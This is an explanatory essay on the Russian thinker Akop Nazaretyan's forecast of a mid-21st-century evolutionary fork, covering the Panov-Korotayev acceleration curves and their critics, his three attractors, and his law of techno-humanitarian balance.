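# Akop Nazaretyan on the coming singularity: collapse, standstill or a cosmic role for intelligence

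## Why did Nazaretyan expect a turning point in the middle of this century?

Akop Nazaretyan (born 1948 or early 1949, died 15 February 2019) was a Russian psychologist and philosopher who treated the history of the universe, life and human society as one process, and expected it to reach a fork around the middle of the 21st century. He trained and first worked as a psychologist. The physicist Alexander Panov, in the obituary *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* (2019), recalled that Nazaretyan started from the puzzle of how nature could produce a mind when physical systems tend to run down. He directed the Eurasian Center for Big History and System Forecasting in Moscow (his papers also call it the Center for Mega-History and System Forecasting), taught at Moscow State University and published more than 300 works, according to his author page at the publisher Sociostudies, *Nazaretyan,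 Akop P*. His main works on this subject are the books *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991) and *Nonlinear Future* (2013), and the paper *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018), which began as a commission from a Stockholm foundation.

### One history from the Big Bang onwards

Megahistory is Nazaretyan's name for what English-speaking historians call Big History, the study of cosmos, life and society as one continuous evolution. It starts with the Big Bang, almost 14 billion years ago, whereas world history starts with the people of the Stone Age, and it looks for trends that hold throughout. Nazaretyan went back this far to improve forecasting. He thought forecasters go wrong because they extend a short recent trend from a single field, such as energy or population, in a straight line, and that studying a longer period and more fields ought to help.

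Nazaretyan found a trend toward greater complexity. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, described it as "moving away from the natural state", meaning that matter has gathered into arrangements that are ever less likely to arise or last by themselves. A cell or a city, for example, survives only while energy flows through it. Development slowed for the first few billion years, until exploding stars scattered heavy elements through space. It began to speed up about 10 billion years ago and, by his account, has sped up ever since.

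Nazaretyan held that evolution moves in jumps, which he called phase transitions. These are crises after which life or society reorganises at a new level of complexity. He proposed that a living system sustains itself by drawing on its surroundings, which wears them down. Sooner or later the methods that sustained it start to do harm, and the system breaks down, stalls, or finds a more complex way to live. Panov's obituary gives the example of farming, which saved the hunters and gatherers of the late Stone Age from dying out but led, thousands of years later, to the agricultural crisis of the late Middle Ages.

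In physics, a bifurcation is a point at which an unstable system can go either of two ways. Nazaretyan preferred the word polyfurcation because he thought there were more than two. Life on Earth could have collapsed or come to a halt at each of its great crises, but each time it happened to recover at a higher level. He expected the next crisis to have the same three possible outcomes, with more at stake than in any before it.

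### From shrinking intervals to a date

Nazaretyan based the timing on calculations by the Australian economist Graeme Snooks, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Panov. Each had put the major transitions of the past in chronological order and noticed that the gaps between them kept shrinking.

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, set out the mathematics most clearly. He listed 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago, through the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the Neolithic revolution, to the information revolution of 1950. If every phase is shorter than the one before it by the same factor, the dates obey a formula:

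tₙ = S − T/αⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of transition number n, T is the length of the whole period, α is the factor by which the phases shrink, and S is the date toward which the transitions converge. Panov's best fit gave α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and S = 2004 ± 15 years. Snooks had earlier proposed a factor of 3.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a series has an end date. Suppose the first phase lasts 900 years, the next 300, the next 100, and each later phase a third as long as the one before. All the phases together last 900 / (1 − 1/3) = 1,350 years. The first five take up about 1,344 of those years, and infinitely many more would have to fit into the remaining six. Each phase takes up two thirds of the time left before the end date, or about 63 per cent with Panov's factor.

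A graph of transitions per year climbs ever more steeply and becomes vertical at the date S. That date is the singularity, in the mathematical sense of a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and it does not by itself involve superhuman machines. Nazaretyan called the vertical part of the graph the Snooks-Panov vertical.

Nazaretyan took the infinite result to mean that the rule behind it was about to fail, not that history would really run infinitely fast. He expected the pattern that evolution on Earth had followed for four billion years to end this century, in a transition comparable to the emergence of life. If the curve is real, the arithmetic supports his claim that the pattern must end, but not that the transition will be so large, because trends often flatten out without anything momentous replacing them.

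Nazaretyan had a separate reason for naming the middle of the century. He believed that harmful mutations were accumulating because modern medicine keeps alive many children who would once have died. He wrote that a straight-line projection put irreversible damage to human brains at around 2050 unless people took countermeasures. He warned other forecasters against short, single-field, linear extrapolations of this kind.

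### Korotayev's re-analysis

Andrey Korotayev, who worked at the centre Nazaretyan directed, re-examined the numbers in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He used Panov's list and one that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had made famous, with 27 milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the sequencing of the human genome. For each milestone, Korotayev divided one by the number of years until the next to get a rate of transitions per year, and then searched for the curve that fitted best.

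For the Modis-Kurzweil list he obtained

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

and for Panov's list

rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

where t is the calendar year. The curves account for 99.89 and 99.91 per cent of the variation. Both exponents are so close to 1 that he dropped them, which leaves a plain hyperbola: the rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. This is Panov's law in another form, since phases that each use up a fixed share of the time left must behave this way. In round numbers, the curve has one transition per century 200 years before the singularity and one per millennium 2,000 years before it.

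Korotayev did not expect the rate to shoot upwards in 2027 or 2029, mainly because of what had happened to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the year 1 had also followed a hyperbola, with its singularity on 13 November 2026. Korotayev's rounded version of their formula gives 215 billion people one year before its singularity. Real growth left the curve in the early 1970s, and the November date passed with a little over eight billion people alive. He concluded that the milestones would also depart from their curve. The singularity marks an inflection, the point at which an accelerating process starts to slow, and he held that the slowing had already begun. He also cited work from 2018 or earlier on slower economic and scientific growth.

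In a footnote, Korotayev listed Nazaretyan among those who take the formula literally. This is unfair, because Nazaretyan states outright in the 2017 article that the old pattern cannot continue. Both men thought the acceleration was ending, but Korotayev expected a long slowdown afterwards, while Nazaretyan expected either collapse, a standstill or a cosmic role for intelligence.

Korotayev had the stronger case about the date. Nazaretyan was wrong to write that researchers had extrapolated the curve and agreed, almost unanimously, on the middle of the century. Snooks never calculated a singularity. Kurzweil believed the growth was exponential, and an exponential curve has no singularity. Panov did calculate one, and his result was 2004.

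| Date | Basis | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 ± 15 years | Panov's list of transitions | Panov |
| 13 November 2026 | World population, years 1 to 1958 | von Foerster and colleagues |
| 2027 | Panov's list, fitted again | Korotayev |
| 2029 | Modis-Kurzweil list | Korotayev |
| 2045 | No fitted hyperbola | Kurzweil |
| "Around the mid 21st century" | Other researchers' work | Nazaretyan |

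Of the six dates, only Kurzweil's 2045 is near the middle of the century, and it did not come from this curve. The difference between 2004 and 2050 is negligible on a scale of four billion years, but Nazaretyan was making a forecast about people now alive, and for them it matters that two of the dates have passed.

Later writers have not settled on one reading. *The Singularity in Big History*, by Korotayev and LePoire, introduces a 2020 volume of essays in which some contributors foresee a technological singularity, some expect the curve to level off, and others see no pattern at all. Korotayev kept both dates and the slowdown in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of his paper. The newest challenge is *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024, revised March 2025), in which the physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto re-examined both lists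 and questioned whether there is a singularity at all.

### Is the vertical real?

Bellina and colleagues treat each new milestone as a combination of things that already exist, so the possibilities multiply as those things accumulate. Their equations yield the same hyperbola if time is continuous. If time advances in steps, growth is still explosive, but the total stays finite at every date. On this view, the vertical is an artifact of drawing a smooth curve through separate events. Similarly, the phases in the toy example add up to 1,350 years only if they can shrink to a day, then a second, and so on without limit. If every phase must last at least one human generation, there is no end date.

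This takes away Nazaretyan's strongest reason for saying that the trend has to stop at a particular time. It leaves the past acceleration untouched.

Bellina and colleagues also object to treating population and milestones as one process. The population hyperbola describes the number of people, while the milestone hyperbola describes the rate at which new milestones arrive, and the number of milestones grows far more slowly. If they are right, Korotayev cannot simply infer a slowdown in milestones from a slowdown in births. He had noticed the difference himself and responded with calculations by Alexey Fomin. According to these, population has grown roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times between one transition in human history and the next, and the intervals have shortened by about the same factor. That would link the two processes, but only for human history, which is a tiny fraction of the four billion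 years the series covers.

The lists are a bigger worry. Panov admitted that no exact method exists for choosing biospheric revolutions and offered his list as a hypothesis. He also said that any date on it could move by up to 30 per cent, relative to the present, without harming the analysis. He relied on Nazaretyan for the signs of a revolution, and on Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued that history accelerates, for the periods of human history. Nazaretyan presented Panov's result as independent confirmation, but it rested partly on Nazaretyan's own ideas. In his obituary of Nazaretyan, Panov recalled that reading the 2001 book was like a veil falling from his eyes, and he found the idea of a single law of acceleration for both life and society already in the 1991 book.

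Modis and Panov are a better case. They worked without knowledge of each other and, as Korotayev showed, did not share any sources. Their lists agree closely in both name and date on only one event, the origin of life. They hardly correspond for most of the time between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans. Korotayev had many complaints about the choices and dates in both lists, but he was won over because two such different lists produced nearly the same curve.

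The pattern could also arise because people know more about the recent past and draw finer distinctions within it. If someone picks two or three turning points from the last thousand years, two or three more from the last ten thousand, and so on back to the beginning, the gaps will be roughly proportional to their distance from the present. This produces the same hyperbola, with a singularity close to the date the list was made. Panov's calculation, first presented in November 2003, put the singularity in 2004. Korotayev's method put it more than twenty years later, a small shift against a span of billions of years. Two unrelated lists would also agree under this explanation, and a close fit to the curve does not establish which explanation is correct.

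Panov's list can be checked against single branches of life. Researchers in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) fitted a related law to the major evolutionary events of seven lineages. They found that evolution sped up in primates, dinosaurs and horses, but slowed down in echinoderms (the group that includes starfish and sea urchins) and in the early stages of rodent evolution. They saw no reason for the end date to be the same across the whole tree of life. Panov's list switches to apes about 24 million years ago and follows the human line from then on, and a list that followed echinoderms instead would not point to the 21st century.

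With Panov's factor and a limit of 2027, the curve also implies that at least three further transitions, each on a par with the Neolithic revolution, should have taken place between 2000 and 2026. Perhaps someone could name three candidates, but that would prove little without a rule for what counts as a transition. Panov was more careful here than Nazaretyan. He called his formula a description of past events, with no theory behind it, and said that it could not support serious prediction of the far future.

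### Extinctions and the asteroid

Nazaretyan drew one more conclusion from the regular spacing, and it is the weakest part of his case. Scientists had long explained the great extinctions by outside blows such as meteorites, volcanoes and changes of climate. He replied that meteorites had fallen and volcanoes erupted throughout the four billion years, and yet the transitions had arrived as if on a timetable. The causes must therefore lie within the system. The table of acceleration, he wrote, "debunks this approach for good and all". One of his examples was the end of the dinosaurs. (The English text of 2017 has "pangolins", probably a translator's slip, since the Russian word *yashcher* can mean either.)

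The physical evidence is against him. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and three colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the end of the dinosaurs' era contains far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids. Geologists later identified a crater of the right age, about 66 million years, and roughly 180 kilometres across, under the Yucatán coast of Mexico. Researchers still argue over how much the huge volcanic eruptions in India at about that time contributed, but eruptions are also an outside cause. Panov's sources included the 1980 paper, and Modis included "asteroid collision" in his description of the milestone.

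The timetable is also too loose to rule out an asteroid. With Panov's 30 per cent tolerance, the extinction of the dinosaurs would fit the curve if it happened at any time from about 86 to 46 million years ago. Modis dated it to 54.6 million years ago, some 11 million years too late, and his list still gave an almost perfect fit.

A milder version of Nazaretyan's idea still holds. He held that the forms which carry life through a crisis come from a reserve of variety that mattered little beforehand, and the small mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs fit that description. The asteroid explains why the dinosaurs died, but much of what came next depended on the mammals already living. His forecast for this century does not need the stronger version, because nuclear weapons are of human making regardless of what killed the dinosaurs.

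## What are the three outcomes he described?

Nazaretyan called the three outcomes attractors. In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move toward and then stay near. A marble in a bowl, for example, ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. A society in deep crisis is more like a marble on a ridge with hollows on every side, where a small push can decide which way it rolls. Many paths lead to each outcome, so Nazaretyan thought a forecaster could describe the outcomes without knowing which path a society would take.

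He distinguished the attractors by how far each takes civilization from equilibrium, the dead state to which a body or a city decays when its energy supply stops. On the simple attractor, civilization moves toward that state. On the horizontal attractor it stays at the distance it has reached, and on the vertical attractor it moves further away by becoming more complex.

He also called the horizontal and vertical attractors "strange". Mathematicians use that word for the intricate, never-repeating patterns of certain chaotic systems, but Nazaretyan used it for any lasting condition far from equilibrium. Nazaretyan (2013), in *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century"), compared the horizontal attractor to the Lotka-Volterra model, in which the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in a repeating cycle. That model has no such attractor, because if a disease kills half the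 hares, the hares and lynxes start a new cycle and do not return to the old one. His terms are best read as metaphors, since he did not derive the three outcomes from equations.

### Simple attractor: collapse

In the 2013 article, Nazaretyan listed wars fought with cheap new weapons, a global ecological catastrophe and the biological degeneration of the species. He found such scenarios easy to write and quite plausible.

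Nazaretyan worried most about weapons. He drew on the American computer engineer Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that knowledge itself was becoming a means of mass destruction. Building a nuclear warhead takes scarce material and the resources of a state, but misusing genetic engineering might take only training and fairly cheap equipment, both of which become easier to get as education spreads. Nazaretyan expected governments to lose control of such weapons, which would then reach small groups with no habit of thinking ahead.

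He was calmer about the environment. By 2017 he thought humanity had more or less learned to deal with pollution and population growth. He pointed out that 7.5 million hunter-gatherers had been enough to wreck ecosystems and wipe out most large animals in the late Stone Age, so better methods could matter more than a smaller population. He was too optimistic about the climate, because carbon dioxide was still building up in the air when he wrote.

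He also thought nuclear war much less likely than in the 1950s and 1960s, because people had adjusted to the danger. He wrote this before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought nuclear threats back into European politics. T. S. Eliot wrote that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and in 2018 Nazaretyan suggested that the 20th century could have ended with the bang and the 21st might end with the whimper. He imagined a slide back to medieval conditions and then further back, which most people would hardly notice. But he wrote that the decline could take anything from several days to millennia, and people would notice a collapse that took days.

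Nazaretyan thought the decline would end with Earth like the Moon or Mars, without minds or life. Civilization would break down first, leaving a biosphere without people, and then the biosphere would break down too. He doesn't explain the second step in any of his scenarios. Bacteria live kilometres underground, and life survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. He held that the human mind now steers the joint system of nature and culture, which he called the anthroposphere, but life existed for almost four billion years without a human mind. Astronomers expect the brightening Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, far longer than his "millennia".

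### Would harmful mutations damage the brain by 2050?

Biological degeneration is the only one of these scenarios that Nazaretyan dated, and it is the basis for his own mid-century timing. He forecast that harmful mutations would build up because medicine weakens natural selection, and that by about 2050 they would damage the brain unless genetic engineering or something similar prevented it.

Some of his figures are wrong. Nazaretyan wrote that only a third of English children in the early 19th century lived past the age of five, but historians estimate that about two thirds did. He also wrote that lifespans had quadrupled in two hundred years. In England life expectancy has roughly doubled, and a fourfold rise fits only the deadliest cities of the time. Both mistakes exaggerate how much natural selection has weakened. He also called the build-up exponential but projected it in a straight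 line.

Geneticists take the basic idea seriously. A newborn has around 70 new mutations, and in 2012 Peter Keightley estimated that about two are harmful. Michael Lynch warned in 2010 that industrial societies could expect a substantial loss of fitness, meaning the ability to survive and reproduce, over the next few centuries. In 2016 he added that the brain was a particular concern, because so many genes affect it, and that the damage might become measurable within a few generations.

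Nazaretyan had found a real long-term problem, but he had no good reason to place it in this century. Only a little more than one generation separates 2017 from 2050, and most of the adults of 2050 are already alive. At one per cent per generation, about the low end of Lynch's estimates, the loss would come to less than ten per cent over the two centuries since child mortality began to fall, even if selection had stopped completely. Selection has continued, since many pregnancies still end early because of faulty chromosomes. Infections also killed many of the children who died in earlier centuries, often regardless of their genes.

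### Horizontal attractor: a standstill

Nazaretyan changed his mind about a standstill. In the 2013 article he supposed that some unknown mechanism might preserve society at the peak of its possible complexity, and compared this to the "bright communist tomorrow" of Soviet propaganda. In *Nonlinear Future*, published the same year, he considered a standstill unstable and unable to last indefinitely. The news site Transcend (2022) printed part of the book's explanation in English: a civilization that stops developing also stops gaining control over large-scale processes, so it remains vulnerable to the ageing of the Earth and the Sun.

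By 2018 Nazaretyan was attributing the standstill to virtual reality. People would move the core of their social life into it, and evolution would stall, possibly for a long time. He called this an "escapist civilization" but did not explain how it would work. Presumably people who can have adventure and success in a simulation would lose interest in changing the physical world, though their computers would still need power and repairs.

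In 2017 Nazaretyan recalled that his group had expected realistic virtual battles to satisfy people's appetite for strong emotions and so make real violence less likely. A year later he described a dead end in which virtual reality played a central part. Both views could be true if games prevent a collapse but also remove the drive to go further, though he did not say so.

In every version the standstill ends in decay, but how much this matters depends on when the decay comes. A society that lasts until the Sun destroys it would have around a billion years, which would look like success to anyone alive today. A standstill of only a few centuries is hard to distinguish from a slow collapse, which he said could take millennia. He never said how long a standstill must last to count as a separate attractor.

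### Vertical attractor, and two happier forecasts

On the vertical attractor, evolution passes from a planetary phase to a cosmic one, and intelligence begins to influence the universe on a large scale. Nazaretyan did not consider this idyllic. The mind would have to change radically, perhaps by merging with machines, and humans might not last as a biological species. He believed that progress had always been the alternative to destruction rather than a path from worse to better, and that each earlier step upward had brought the extinction of species or the ruin of whole societies.

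For this reason he considered Panov's and Snooks's forecasts nearly utopian. By his account, Panov expected evolution to level off into long-lasting stability, while Snooks expected it to keep accelerating without end. Nazaretyan objected that both ignored what would be lost. Snooks's forecast also has a mathematical problem. If each interval is a third as long as the one before, the intervals add up to a finite time, so the pattern can't continue past a fixed date. Endless acceleration would require the intervals to shrink more slowly.

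The objection is somewhat unfair to Panov. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov (2015) wrote that to get through the crisis, a civilization must deter aggression, restrict material consumption, overcome the self-interest of states and companies, and make care for nature almost an instinct. He accepted that this might require laws and punishments, and said nobody knew whether humanity would change fast enough. Panov therefore did expect people to have to accept limits, though these were milder than what Nazaretyan expected, which was the loss of part of the existing world.

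They disagreed about space as well. Panov thought a civilization emerging from the crisis would have neither the time nor the resources to expand rapidly beyond its planet. He recalled a 1970s forecast of a space station for 25 to 100 people some time after 1985. The International Space Station usually houses seven. He also expected science to lose its leading role to other forms of culture, because its exponential growth could not last. In Nazaretyan's terms this is close to a horizontal attractor, but Panov did not think that evolution would stop or that decay had to follow.

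### What odds did he give?

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in 2003 that civilization had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Nazaretyan also put the odds at fifty-fifty at the time. By 2017 he considered this "too optimistic", but he did not offer a new figure.

The first decade of the century had encouraged him, when about 500,000 people a year died by violence worldwide. That was around seven in every 100,000, and fewer than died by suicide. But from 2011 on, he saw leaders thinking less far ahead, international law losing its force and a taste for "small victorious wars" spreading.

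Neither man calculated these odds, and they were estimating slightly different things. Rees was writing about survival, but when Nazaretyan cited him, he added in brackets that surviving would include gaining "a cosmic relevance". A civilization at a standstill also survives, at least for the century, so if survival has a 50 per cent chance and a standstill is possible, the chance of the cosmic phase must be below 50 per cent.

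### Could any future fall outside the scheme?

Nazaretyan's three attractors are that complexity falls, stays level or rises. That alone is not a prediction, because it covers every possible future. His forecast becomes informative only when he adds that the fall ends in a dead planet, the level stretch ends in decay and the rise leads into the cosmos. With those additions, the three outcomes no longer cover every possible future.

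In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, David LePoire described a future that these three outcomes leave out. He suggested that growth may continue at a calmer pace once the acceleration ends, giving people time to test new technologies and repair the damage. Complexity would still be rising, so this is not a standstill, but it doesn't require a cosmic role for intelligence. LePoire also used the example of a forest growing back after a fire. It becomes more complex until it runs short of a resource such as water, then becomes somewhat simpler without collapsing. A society could do the same, and it would make little sense to group that with a collapse that ends in a lifeless Earth.

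It would also be hard to tell which outcome had occurred. Nazaretyan wrote that the matter would be settled this century. But if people in 2100 live much as they do now, with somewhat better machines, he could call this the start of a decline lasting millennia, a standstill, or a delay before the cosmic phase. He did rule out permanent stability and progress without drawbacks, but the claim about stability would take a very long time to check.

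### What can survivors learn from the past?

Nazaretyan believed that Earth had taken the upward path at every earlier crisis, and that other planets had taken the other paths. He based the second belief on a principle from systems theory, that everything possible happens somewhere. This argument requires a great many planets with life. He inferred that they exist from the hypothesis that life began once and travelled on meteorites to every suitable planet in the galaxy. There is no direct evidence for that hypothesis, and even with enough planets, the principle does not give the probability of any outcome.

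In the 2013 article, Nazaretyan noted that people can discuss the past only because Earth went upward each time. He also concluded that the overwhelming majority of planets had failed, which does not follow. Suppose that a million planets each face 19 crises, the number of transitions on Panov's list. If the chance of getting through each crisis is 50 per cent, about two planets survive all 19. If it is 99 per cent, about 826,000 do. In both cases, observers on a surviving planet would find that it had come through every crisis, so they could not tell from its history alone how many other planets had failed.

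An unbroken record is therefore poor evidence that the next crisis will go well. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a similar point about natural disasters, and called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". The philosopher Teruji Thomas has disputed that this biases estimates of the risk, because our existence is evidence that the risks were low. The disagreement depends on how surprising Earth's survival is. It is surprising if Earth is the only planet that matters, but much less so if there were a million planets and somebody was bound to survive on one of them. Nazaretyan assumed many planets, so he had little reason to be reassured by the record.

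The next crisis may also differ from earlier ones, because a single worldwide civilization has no others to take over if it fails. In a passage that Transcend reprinted, Panov pointed out that evolution used to continue when its less flexible parts died out, because other parts took the lead. Small mammals outlived the dinosaurs, for example, and when an empire failed, its neighbours remained.

However, survivorship bias hides only total failures. Many societies collapsed while others carried on, and the collapsed ones left ruins and records. These are better evidence about what gets a society through a crisis than the fact that life on Earth has never died out.

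## What decides which outcome follows, and what part do values and restraint play?

Nazaretyan compared societies that had destroyed themselves and found a regular relation between the power of a society's technology, the quality of its cultural regulation and its stability. Cultural regulation means the values, customs and norms that keep people from using all the power they have. His law of techno-humanitarian balance holds that the more powerful a society's tools and weapons are, the better its restraints must be for it to survive. Societies with inadequate restraints ruin themselves while others survive, and over thousands of years this selection favours cultures whose restraints match their technology. He thought the same condition would decide which of the three attractors the whole planet reaches.

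The law applies to farming tools as well as weapons. In many of his cases, people worked the land harder and harder until it failed, and their society failed with it.

### The formula

Nazaretyan wrote the law as a ratio:

Sᵢ = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

Here Sᵢ is internal stability, the ability to avoid disasters of one's own making. R is the quality of regulation, T is technological power, and f₁ and f₂ are functions he did not specify. A second formula, Sₑ = g(T, …), covers stability against outside shocks such as drought or invasion, and this stability rises with technology. Taken together, the formulas imply that a technically advanced society is less vulnerable to outside shocks but more vulnerable to the actions of its own leaders and crowds.

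As a toy example, let regulation R and power T both start at 1, and let stability be R divided by T. If power doubles while regulation improves by half, stability falls to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. People behave better than before but are less safe, because their restraint has grown more slowly than their power.

However, the result depends on the functions. If danger grows only with the square root of power, the same changes give 1.5 / 1.41, or about 1.06, and the society has become slightly safer. Nazaretyan gave no units for R or T and never specified the functions, so the formula summarizes his idea but can't be used to tell whether a real society is in danger.

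### From success to crisis

In his account, a new technology gives people power that their old restraints were not made for, and they begin to feel that they can do anything and get away with it. Their ambitions grow, and each victory makes them impatient for another. They develop a taste for "small victorious wars", a phrase usually credited to the Russian minister Vyacheslav von Plehve before the war with Japan in 1904, which Russia lost. Strong emotion then makes complicated situations look simple, and leaders act on impulse. Regulation gets worse just when technology has become more powerful, and both changes lower the ratio of regulation to technological power. The society then either breaks down or develops new restraints.

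Nazaretyan saw these symptoms mainly in the West after the Cold War. In *Национальная идея в «век бифуркаций»* ("The National Idea in the 'Century of Bifurcations'", 2016), he recalled that Western crowds had protested in January 1991 against a UN-approved war to free Kuwait. In 1999, he wrote, the same countries greeted the bombing of Yugoslavia with enthusiasm. He does not mention that millions of people marched against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, in some of the largest anti-war protests ever held.

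The same article proposed Russia as the world's stabilising power, although it criticised the "patriotism" on Russian television. Six years later the Russian government sent its army towards Kyiv, apparently expecting a quick victory. This fits Nazaretyan's description of the syndrome better than most of his own examples do. The sequence he described is believable, but he was not good at recognising who was going through it.

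### Nuclear weapons as a successful adaptation

Nazaretyan distinguished a threat, which is anything that can do harm, from a danger, which also depends on how ready people are to meet the threat. He pointed out that people have more accidents at home than in the street because they relax at home. Nuclear weapons remained a threat throughout the Cold War, but he thought the danger had fallen by the late 1970s, once people believed out of habit, rather than because of arguments, that nobody could use them. A 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The 2016 article also credits Soviet diplomats with refusing in the early 1970s to treat small battlefield warheads as more acceptable than large ones.

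He concluded that even the most destructive weapon saves lives once a society has adjusted to it. He argued that bronze, steel and firearms had all come to save lives after they had caused a surge in killing and destroyed the societies that could not adapt.

Nazaretyan's best evidence is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is hard to say how much of this was adaptation and how much was luck, since much depended on the judgement of individual Soviet officers in 1962 and again in 1983. His other example, that regular clashes between India and Pakistan stopped after both had the bomb, is wrong. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, fought at Kargil a year later, and exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025. The bomb may have kept these conflicts small.

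Many people also died during the adjustment. Nazaretyan estimated that the local wars of the Cold War killed up to 25 million. That is up to about 14 deaths a year for every 100,000 people, averaged over 45 years and a typical world population of four billion.

### Has killing become rarer?

If selection has worked as Nazaretyan believed, people should kill each other less often even as their weapons improve and they live closer together. He checked this with the bloodshed ratio, which is the average number of killings per unit of time divided by the population. It includes killings in war, political repression and everyday violence. The ratio for 2000 to 2010 was about 7 per 100,000 a year, which Nazaretyan called a record low.

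One of his sources, the World Health Organization's 2002 report on violence, gives a much higher figure for the start of that decade. It attributes 520,000 deaths in 2000 to homicide and 310,000 to war, or about 14 per 100,000 people. The combined deaths slightly exceed the 815,000 suicides that year, although he wrote that violence killed fewer people than suicide did. His figure fits 2010, when there were fewer wars, much better than 2000.

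The long decline is well documented in some places. The criminologist Manuel Eisner found that the homicide rate in western Europe fell from several tens per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages to about one in the middle of the 20th century. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley estimated roughly 500 war deaths per 100,000 a year for small tribal societies, but other anthropologists object that his examples were unusually violent. The cause of the decline is also open to argument. Courts and police would count as cultural regulation on Nazaretyan's terms, but surgeons who save stabbing victims also lower the ratio without making anybody more restrained.

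Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb raised a more serious objection in 2016. They examined wars of the past two thousand years and found that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. An average taken over quiet years is therefore too low, by a factor of about three in their estimate. The largest wars are also, on average, more than a century apart, so seventy years without one doesn't show that anything has changed. Aaron Clauset reached a similar result for wars between states in 2018. He found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance.

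Suppose, for example, that a war kills a tenth of humanity once every 500 years on average. Such wars would add 20 deaths per 100,000 people to the true yearly rate, almost three times Nazaretyan's total, yet most people would live and die without one appearing in the statistics. The objection matters much less for murder, because murders are frequent and each incident kills only one or two people. Nazaretyan listed an essay by Taleb on this point as the first reference in his 2018 paper. He cited it only for a remark about a conference and did not answer the objection when he discussed the falling ratio.

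More recent figures support only part of his pessimism about the years after 2011. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946, and about 160,000 deaths from organised violence. The United Nations counted 458,000 homicides in 2021. Together, these deaths come to a little under 8 per 100,000 people, with some counted twice. War has got worse, as he said, but the bloodshed ratio is still close to the figure he called a record because most of the deaths are homicides. The ratio is therefore a poor warning of the catastrophe he feared, since it barely changes even when the number of wars reaches a record.

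### Can anyone measure restraint before a collapse?

The bloodshed ratio measures what happened, but the law is about the restraints in place beforehand. Without a separate measure of those restraints, the law is close to circular, because the only evidence that a society's regulation was strong enough is that the society survived. For example, Nazaretyan called medieval China a textbook case of regulation so far ahead of technology that society stagnated. But China in those centuries had gunpowder, printing and the compass, and huge rebellions and invasions brought down its dynasties.

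Nazaretyan's remarks about flattened thinking suggest a proper test of the law. He reported that in the speeches of leading statesmen, words such as "union" and "consolidation" kept appearing together with the word "against". In 1977 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock had already taken a more systematic approach, scoring diplomatic messages by how many sides of a question the writer recognised and how well the writer connected them. The scores were lower in the crises that led to war in 1914 and 1950 than in three that ended peacefully, including the Cuban missile crisis. Five crises are not many, and such scores cover only one part of what Nazaretyan meant by regulation. Still, researchers could score many countries in advance and then see which ones ran into disaster, a test Nazaretyan did not attempt.

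### The common enemy and the common cause

Nazaretyan, a psychologist, looked for better restraints in what people live for rather than in child-rearing or law. He called the meaning of life the nucleus of this century's global problems.

Tribes, churches, nations and classes have kept the peace among their own members by turning aggression against a common enemy. Serving the group against that enemy also gave people a sense of purpose. Nazaretyan thought this worked for most of history, when a culture only had to control violence and direct it outwards, and war between groups even helped societies develop. Now that weapons are cheap and can do damage on a world scale, directing violence at outsiders is no longer safe, and a culture has to eliminate physical violence altogether.

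He called this delayed dysfunction. Like farming before it, having a common enemy had served people well and then begun to do harm. People can't just give it up, because their sense of purpose depends on it. He believed that after a long peace, life starts to feel empty and crowds begin to miss their old enemies. In his view, communism and liberal democracy had lost their power to inspire, and many people were returning to religious or national fundamentalism to fill the gap.

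Nazaretyan's alternative was a common cause, a shared task without an enemy, such as repairing the damage done by human thoughtlessness. He thought the nuclear agreements of the 1960s had worked this way, because an impersonal danger held the two sides together. As experimental proof he cited only the Robbers Cave study by Muzafer Sherif and colleagues.

In the summer of 1954 Sherif's team took 22 boys aged about eleven to a camp in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, who named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. After a week apart, the groups met in a tournament for prizes. They soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not help. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. Hostility faded over several days. The share of Rattlers' friendship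 choices that went to Eagles rose from about 6 to 36 per cent, and most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

The experiment shows that a shared task can calm a quarrel between children who have known each other for three weeks. Nations have longer histories of conflict, and no camp staff to arrange shared problems for them. The psychologist Gina Perry, in a 2018 book based on Sherif's archives, described how the staff had encouraged the hostility. She also described an earlier attempt in 1953, which failed because the boys had made friends before the researchers separated them and would not turn on each other. That failure helps Nazaretyan's case, since it suggests that enmity is not so easy to produce. The water problem helps it less, because the staff told the boys that vandals might be to blame, so the shared task also involved a possible enemy.

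### Could people live without a "them"?

Nazaretyan turned this into a test of whether a civilization is mature enough to survive. It passes if its people can hold long-range purposes, and act together on them, without a religion, nation or class that divides the world into friends and foes. He did not know whether people could do this, and he wondered how far conscience could develop before they lost the will to do anything.

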